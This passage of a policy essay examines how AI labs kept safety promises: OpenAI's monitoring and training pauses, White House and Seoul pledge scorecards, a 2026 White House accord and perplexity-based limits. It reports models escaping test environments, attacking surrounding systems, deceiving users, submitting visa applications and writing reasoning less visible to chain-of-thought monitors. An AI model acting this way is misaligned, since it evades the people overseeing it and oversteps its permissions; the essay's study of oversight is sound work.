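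OpenAI probably monitors a larger share of its models' activity than it used to. In August the rules covered training and evaluation with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all internal use of Astra with tools. By November OpenAI was monitoring all use of its frontier models in research and by its own staff, and most use by customers. The number of agents also matters, because each one produces output to check. OpenAI once used 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem.

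A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, because it came from internal research. Absorbing the cost is a real sacrifice only if OpenAI could have used the monitoring chips profitably, and it probably could. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra was so high in September that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Any chips OpenAI could have moved from monitoring to ChatGPT would have let it accept more subscribers.

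The monitoring overhead may fall below 20%. Anthropic used a similar two-stage design to cut the computation its weapons classifiers need by more than 96%. If OpenAI achieves a similar reduction, its continued monitoring will be weaker evidence of commitment to safety.

### Anthropic's answer in August

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI explained its slowdown, Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safety measures held, and pointed to a 186-page report on its models' risks. Anthropic had usually been the more openly cautious of the two companies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the disagreement might put them on different release schedules as both prepared to sell shares.

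Anthropic and OpenAI could both have been right, Anthropic about its own models and OpenAI about Astra. The case for a pause depends on how dangerous a lab's models are and how well the lab can contain them, and OpenAI had just learned that its containment did not work. Anthropic's argument also suited its interests, because the company stood to gain customers if OpenAI's next models were late.

It acted more cautiously than this position suggests, partially pausing its own training for several weeks that summer. Both labs slowed some of their training, and the main difference between them in mid-August was what they told the public.

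Even so, Anthropic's statement suggests that the market did not require OpenAI to hold back its largest run. Anthropic is a close competitor with similar customers, and there is no sign that they objected when it publicly rejected a slowdown. OpenAI also held the run back despite having a competitor clause that might later let it lower its safeguards. But the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI's models had caused a much better-known breach, so it had more to lose from another one.

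### Pachocki's case for slowing down

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the fullest argument for the safety explanation three days after Astra's release. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The essay reasons roughly as follows:

1. Training produces systems that people cannot fully understand, and the results of large runs sometimes surprise the researchers.
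2. A model can behave well in training but fail to apply the same values in new situations. In the July breach, the agents avoided tricking people but ignored other limits.
3. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of when this will happen, so they depend on watching what models do and how they reason.
4. That kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable.
5. Developers should therefore scale up their models only as fast as their confidence in safety allows.

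The fourth and most specific step concerns OpenAI's main method of monitoring a model, which is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing this reasoning in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at controlling what they write, and can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

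Pachocki also argued that attackers will have powerful AI, so defenders will need models at least as good to protect important systems. Pachocki considered this the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly, but not an excuse for recklessness. The essay promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and OpenAI halted training again two weeks later.

In the essay, Pachocki also described the pressure to compete, writing that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improving AI because this was the only way to stay at the frontier. He called for safety standards that bind every developer, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. A lab that cared only about profit might ask for this too. The essay is better evidence of what Pachocki believes than of what OpenAI will do when a long delay threatens its position.

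### Other reasons OpenAI had to slow down

The breach exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and new laws. On 10 August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, threatening Senate action if they did not act. All three companies' models had been involved in incidents. TechSpot wondered how much the threat had influenced OpenAI.

The threat in Sanders's letter probably did not cause the two-week pause. On 18 August, OpenAI described the pause as already over, so it must have begun by about 4 August, before Sanders wrote and before OpenAI announced its finding about Astra. The threat may still have affected how much OpenAI disclosed and how long it kept its largest run on hold. But Anthropic received the same letter and publicly declined to slow down, so the threat alone was not enough to make a lab announce a pause.

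The planned stock listing gave OpenAI reasons both to slow down and to keep going. OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so it depends on investors. Another breach just before a share sale could be very expensive, but so could falling behind Anthropic. The halt in new Pro subscriptions suggests that the company was short of chips rather than customers, which makes it less likely that OpenAI used safety to excuse disappointing growth.

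OpenAI had also lost several senior alignment researchers and its head of ethics, and former researchers' public warnings had spread widely. Even a lab that cared only about profit might accept a short pause to keep the rest of its team.

Product quality is the best commercial explanation for shelving GPT-6.1. Businesses do not want an agent that deceives them or opens applications without permission, and they would notice these faults quickly. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported Jain's explanation that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A car company would delay a faster car with unreliable brakes for similar reasons. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when OpenAI had a good reason to look responsible.

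Product quality is a weaker explanation for the August pause, because the models OpenAI stopped training were not yet available to customers, and most of the danger was to outsiders or to OpenAI's own research systems. A profit-seeking company would still have fixed the weaknesses that let its models escape, because the next victim might sue. Such a company would have had less reason to demand more evidence of alignment before restarting its largest run. I think OpenAI did so partly out of genuine concern about safety, although this delayed the run by weeks rather than months.

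### What OpenAI's written rules left out

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised safeguards during the development of any critical model, whether or not it planned to release it. The July breach came mainly from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had not rated critical, so the rule did not cover it. Astra, the first model rated critical, was not involved in the breach, and OpenAI began its two-week pause before the rule applied to Astra.

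A reader of the framework in 2025 also could not have known whether OpenAI would wait a month or a year. The framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI itself decided when they met that standard. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI had some evidence that those weeks helped. It gave models tasks like those in the July breach and measured how often they tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs without its normal safeguards, and Astra in none. But the next version, GPT-6.1, failed OpenAI's alignment tests within a month, so outsiders may learn little about a model from its predecessor's good results.

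Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director who co-wrote CSET's brief on costly signals, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that slowing down should mean taking enough time to meet a safety standard, not waiting a fixed period. By that test, the hold on the largest run is better evidence than the two-week pause, because OpenAI restarted the run only after putting new safety and security requirements in place. But the company wrote those requirements and judged for itself whether it had met them.

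Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety group Fathom, also thought the effort looked genuine, and said that how long it lasted and how robust it proved would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is modest evidence that its caution lasted beyond Astra's release. But no rival had yet taken a clear lead while OpenAI waited, so the company has not had to choose between a long pause and staying at the frontier.

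Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had backed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter on tools for slowing AI development. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI also proposed stricter rules for developers, including itself. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It described a full safety case, a structured argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

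### Making the next pause easier

On 18 November OpenAI set out its new practices in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI staff and release to customers, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. It keeps frontier training off the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If the evidence of safety is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

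OpenAI also built Control Room, a central system that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the machines that run the models, so it works even if a researcher has not written a way to stop an experiment. If Control Room fails, the frontier models stop too. OpenAI is working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero.

If staff can stop a model in seconds and restart it once they have checked, a company loses little when they act on an alert that may be false. In July, by contrast, OpenAI had to examine its research jobs one kind at a time, and in September stopping a single job took two and a half hours. Control Room does not reduce the cost of a long pause, because the chips still sit idle or do less valuable work while competitors continue training.

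## The White House and Seoul pledges and how far companies kept them

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own safety rules, so it is hard to compare how well they kept them. In 2023 and 2024, both also signed the same pledges to governments as many of their rivals. Nobody could punish a company for breaking these pledges, so companies' records on them help to show which promises they keep without being forced to.

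### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's summary, called them non-binding. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out what they promised:

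1. Have staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, which is known as red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models from theft.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model.
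7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023.

The White House gave commercial reasons for some of the eight commitments. It described red-teaming as "essential for building successful products" and had companies treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. None of the commitments required a company to spend a set amount or hold back a model for a set time, so a firm that cared only about profit could have signed them all at little cost.

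### How researchers scored 16 companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* covers all 16 signatories. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 smaller promises, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company got a point for each promise that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had kept. Two researchers separately scored each company on each promise. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

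The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. This does not show that the pledge changed what the six did, because a company got full credit for anything it would have done anyway. The companies that signed first also scored higher, and the researchers suspect that their business practices already fitted the commitments better.

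Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2%. That figure is inflated because companies that produce no such content usually got full marks. The eight companies that do produce such content averaged 83.9%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, whichever of the paper's two averages is used. The paper gives their average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another because it scores Palantir, a data analysis company, at zero in its text and at 100% in its tables.

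These scores measure what companies disclose as much as what they do. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company that guarded its model weights well but kept its methods secret would score zero for guarding them. The researchers also ignored leaks and press reports, so a company could score better than it deserved. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research even though it disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

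### Do companies keep only the cheap promises?

If competition determines how much safety companies pay for, we would expect them to keep promises that cost little or are good for business and neglect the rest. The table lists 13 of the 30 promises as a test of this prediction. The six Forum members are the fairest group to examine because some other signatories build few models of their own.

| Promise | Kept by, of all 16 | Kept by, of the 6 Forum members | Likely cost or benefit to the company |
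|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 | 6 | Works as advertising |
| Join a forum on safety | 16 | 6 | Almost free |
| Say what models should not be used for | 15 | 6 | Cheap, and may reduce blame for misuse |
| Advance safety research | 12 | 6 | Flexible, since no amount is set |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws, in at least one of two ways | 8 | 6 | Cheap, and finds faults early |
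| Red-team models with its own staff | 7 | 6 | Takes staff time, but improves the product |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 | 5 | May reveal weaknesses |
| Red-team models with outsiders | 8 | 4 | Takes time and may expose flaws |
| Red-team for every danger on the White House list | 2 | 2 | Needs many kinds of specialist |
| Share non-public information with governments | 2 | 2 | Invites scrutiny |
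| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 | 1 | May delay products |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 or 2 | 1 | Protects valuable property |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | 0 | Cheap, and good publicity |

Most of the table fits the prediction. The promises about sharing information are the best evidence, because they cover the same subject but place different burdens on companies. All 16 companies belonged to a forum, since membership in one US government consortium counted. Only seven belonged to a forum that shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to give the government non-public information.

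The last two rows don't fit the pattern. Teaching the public about AI costs little and improves a company's image, yet no company earned the point for it. Detecting disloyal employees is also in a lab's commercial interest. Companies probably scored low on it because they keep their defences secret, since describing them would help thieves get around them. Secrecy cannot explain why half of the companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, because a reward works only if people know about it.

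The prediction is also hard to disprove, because almost any promise a company keeps can be called cheap or useful to the company. For example, five of the six Forum members published safety evaluations. They might have been willing to accept some cost, or the evaluations might help them win cautious customers such as banks.

The low scores better fit a narrower explanation, that companies avoid promises that give someone else influence over a release. Strengthening a safety team costs little in salaries, but the team may then object to a launch. Google and Inflection earned the point for strengthening their teams by making safety assessments part of launch preparations and letting the teams use a full range of tools to block malicious users. Sharing test results with a government also costs little money, but it can create problems for a company if officials dislike the results.

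### The Seoul promise to publish frameworks

The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 went further than the White House pledges. Nine White House signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed them, as did seven new companies: G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The British and South Korean governments announced the agreement, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text.

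Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. It had to say at what point a model's risks would become intolerable and how it would keep them below that level. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Keeping this promise could cost a company far more than anything it had promised the White House. But there was again no penalty for breaking it, and companies could change their approach if they published their reasons.

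The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the companies' compliance nine days after the 10 February deadline. Ten of the 16 companies had failed to fulfil every part of the promise, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

Publishing a safety framework was easier than keeping the whole pledge. Twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten were among the 16 original signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so they could meet the deadline without writing new ones.

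The total was still 12 in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded Zhipu's framework as published in November 2025. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

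xAI did not release its final framework until August 2025, six months after the deadline, and the final version was weaker than the draft. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that the draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final version a month later left them out. It refers instead to thresholds that xAI "may utilize".

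### What the frameworks contained

METR also recorded which elements each of the 12 frameworks included in December 2025:

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
| Some form of accountability | 12 | None |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
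| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The Seoul text called for thresholds, conditions for halting development and conditions for halting deployment. Only six of the 12 companies had all three in their policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. All 12 included a plan to revise their policy, which costs nothing, but four had no conditions for halting development, which could be very expensive to honour.

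A framework can include an element without committing the company to much, so Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the strength of the wording. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for phrases like "may consider" than for firm promises. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

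These scores are low partly because the standard comes from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. What AI companies have already promised is a more useful comparison. A company that adopted the best provision on each criterion from the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies competed without many of these provisions, so the market did not require them.

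The largest gap was in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them. A framework that combined the best existing provisions would score 75%, but the median framework scored 20%. Eight of the 12 frameworks did not mention an executive responsible for risk. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without interference. As with the White House promises, the missing commitments would often cost little but would give people outside top management more influence.

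Stelling and colleagues judged only the text of the frameworks, so a company could score well without following its own. In its framework, xAI said it would share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, a safety report like GPT-4's system card. The Future of Life Institute still recorded xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey response.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

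Google had a similar dispute over a more widely used model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, saying that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics saw the missing model card as a breach of both the White House and the Seoul pledges.

Google published a six-page model card on 16 April. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, the card did not mention outside testing. Google added a reference to outside testers on 28 April but did not name them. A longer report appeared in late June, three months after people could first use the model.

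In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They wanted Google to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable and name the government agencies and other outsiders involved in testing, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). They also asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it. Google had called the March version experimental and the April one a preview, and had promised a detailed report only with the final version.

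Google responded that it was keeping its public commitments. It told TIME that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute). Google also said it had shared Gemini 2.5 with the institute only after the March release.

The wording of the pledges supports Google on timing. The White House commitments required a report on each significant new model but set no deadline. The Seoul commitments required companies to assess risks before release, but to consider outside tests only "as appropriate". Google's defence is weaker on the Seoul promise to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks, because before the letter Google had refused to confirm whether government agencies had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

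A six-page model card takes little work to write, and Google said it had tested the model before releasing it. Publishing the card on time would have put Google at a commercial disadvantage only if the launch had to wait for it. Three weeks is a long time when rivals release models every few months, so a profit-seeking company would launch first and publish later unless publishing late hurt its reputation. But Google may also have been careless, since it could have published a short summary of its test results on launch day.

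Other companies also disclosed little. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because some of its other models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, so a company can avoid them by deciding that a model does not qualify.

At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to give governments access to their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This was one of the promises that would let outsiders object before a launch.

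### The AI Safety Index of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the most recent of the large scorecards. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, research, news reports and a voluntary company survey. Unlike the White House study, the index therefore includes evidence that companies did not publish themselves.

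The institute says it wants to create reputational pressure on companies. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of the experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their grades, because a strict panel would mark every company down.

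| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | No |

Every company did better on sharing information than on existential safety, which concerns keeping very powerful AI under control. This fits the cost explanation, since publishing documents costs less than solving that problem. But the panel called existing efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate", and nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably, so a company could spend heavily on the problem and still get a D.

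The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies with more safety work to describe may have been more willing to answer, or answering may have raised their grades. Answering cannot be the whole explanation, because Alibaba did not answer and finished only 0.01 grade points behind Z.ai, which did. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their weights and let customers add the safety controls they need.

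The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain dangers. The companies had used those promises to put the costliest part of the Seoul pledge into practice. Changing them did not necessarily break the pledge, because the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, as Anthropic did in February 2026. METR had found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, four of them from these companies.

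## The 2026 accord and proposals for limits on every lab

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of voluntary promises. That summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached beyond their test environments. The companies that signed were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the earlier White House and Seoul pledges, did not sign the accord. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not only about machines smarter than people.

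### What the six companies promised

The accord runs to about a page, plus signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that companies should set up for frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats. The company should also make sure that its models do not break into other systems.
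2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open whether Congress or regulators should later turn the measures into law. It sets no limit on how fast a lab may go, so Gan concluded that it will not slow the race.

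The accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed this kind of self-regulation as "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

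The promises cost OpenAI and Anthropic little, because both already monitored their models and worked with outside evaluators. xAI has more to do, since it got an F in the Future of Life Institute's index and had released Grok 4 without a safety report. Because careful and careless companies signed the same text, a signature is almost no evidence of a company's values. The accord could still raise safety at the companies that had done least.

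### Deadlines without penalties

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that its leaders were the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided" factions in the Cabinet.

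The force's first action was a response to Anthropic. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The force adopted its charter two days after that report (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It then told labs to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

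The accord itself had no dates. In early December the force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
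| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance | End of January 2027 |

Outsiders can check most of these steps, an improvement on the 2023 pledges. But a company can hire an auditor by New Year and wait years for the audit, because the audit itself has no deadline. Companies also choose their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this part of the deal a giant loophole and asked who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the question is fair, because a company that can pick any auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one.

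The promises may be more binding in practice than their wording suggests. Government directives had kept some of Anthropic's models off the market earlier in the year, so a lab has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the White House. That pressure is part of what competition requires, but it depends on what the administration wants and could disappear if that changes.

### Why labs want their rivals bound too

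Several people who run these companies had asked for much more than the accord. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the call. In an open letter published on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

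Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require frontier labs to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models and allow evaluators to work inside the company. The law would let the government block risky training. A lab that had built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The delay would interrupt the process in which each model speeds up work on its successor.

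Gan's model shows why a lab might want a law requiring such a wait but refuse to wait alone. By Gan's monthly figures, a 90-day wait would reduce a lab's expected payoff by roughly 8% if only that lab waited, but by less than 1% if every lab did.

This argument applies only to the expensive parts of the proposal. Risk assessments and outside testing cost far less than a delay, so a lab can adopt them whatever its rivals do, and competition doesn't justify waiting for Congress to act.

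An American law would also not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. If Chinese labs kept going while American labs waited, the American labs would lose some of their lead, and waiting would cost them closer to 8% than to 1%. An international agreement would deal with this, but countries that distrust each other would need some way to check compliance.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would agree on a limit and could pass it only by showing that they had adequate safeguards, after which the next limit would apply. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

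The proposal resembles Anthropic's original policy, which also allowed a lab to continue only when its safeguards matched its model. Anthropic could change that policy on its own, but changing a shared limit would require the other labs' consent. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so the labs would probably need the government's approval.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

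A shared limit needs a unit. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, an idea from Pachocki. It measures how well a model predicts text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that did come next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If the probability is one half, the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid labs from going below a certain perplexity until they had the required safeguards.

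The measure has practical advantages. It gives a single number that changes smoothly as a model improves, and a lab can calculate it during training, before teaching the model particular tasks.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

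The last objection is the most worrying for safety. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it much better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab that had reached the limit could keep improving its models that way. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused this kind of training in 2026 after their models misbehaved. A limit on perplexity alone could lead labs to put more effort into the training that most needs watching.

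Gaming would also be hard to catch. If the labs agreed to measure perplexity on legal documents, for example, a lab could make its model look weaker than it is by leaving legal documents out of its training data. Labs could not prepare for a test whose text was secret, but an independent party would have to hold the text and run the test on every lab's unreleased models.

Kaplan's objections to one measure do not show that shared limits are a bad idea. An agreement could combine perplexity with tests of practical skill and a cap on the computing power used for training. Each added measure would make cheating harder, but it would also give the labs another point to disagree on.

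### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry, or its largest firms, shapes regulation for its own benefit, usually through fixed costs. If a law costs every developer $20 million a year in paperwork and testing, that is 4% of revenue for a firm with $500 million in annual revenue, but only about 0.03% for Anthropic at its current annual revenue rate of $67 billion.

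Parts of Amodei's plan support the charge. Anthropic already assesses its models' risks and has let evaluators in, so a law requiring both would cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic. The power to block training and the compulsory wait support the charge less well. The government would be most likely to block training at the lab with the most advanced model, and the wait would also burden that lab first.

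Federal law can also help companies by replacing stricter state rules. Calvin criticized Anthropic over a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. OpenAI asked for a federal framework in a June 2026 blueprint, which *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined. The blueprint's central idea was "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. A company that sells across the country would save money by following one set of rules rather than several, whether or not it cared about safety.

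Asking for regulation costs a company little if nobody expects the regulation to pass. Suppose a law would cost a lab $300 million a year, and the lab's support would raise the law's chance of passing from 4% to 5%. Asking for the law then raises the lab's expected cost by $3 million. If the lab also gains $40 million from looking responsible, it should ask even if it hopes the law will fail. If its support instead raised the chance of passage by 20 percentage points, its expected cost would rise by $60 million, and only a lab that valued the law itself would ask.

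When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse, by Duball's account. Asking therefore did Anthropic little direct harm. The political harm may have been greater. In May, an order on AI had fallen apart hours before Trump was due to sign it, after objections from Sacks and some technology executives. One source told Axios' *AI+ Government* that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Basu described Amodei in September as a "MAGA bogeyman". Anthropic kept asking, even though a company that needs the government's permission to sell its best models takes a real risk by annoying that government.

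So the request is moderate evidence of commitment in Anthropic's case and weaker evidence for a lab that joined after others had. Outsiders could learn more from a company's lobbying on a bill that had a good chance of passing. If a lab publicly supports regulation but works to remove the provisions that would slow it down, it has shown that it puts its own speed ahead of regulation.

Some labs also want to regulate themselves. In late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, preferred independent standards and audits to a regulator the White House controls. FINRA has power because the law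 requires most brokers to join, and a broker it expels loses its business. But a lab could leave a voluntary authority as soon as the authority's standards became expensive.

### What state and European law already require

The federal government relied on promises, but three states and the European Union passed laws. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027.

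| Law | What large frontier developers must do |
|---|---|
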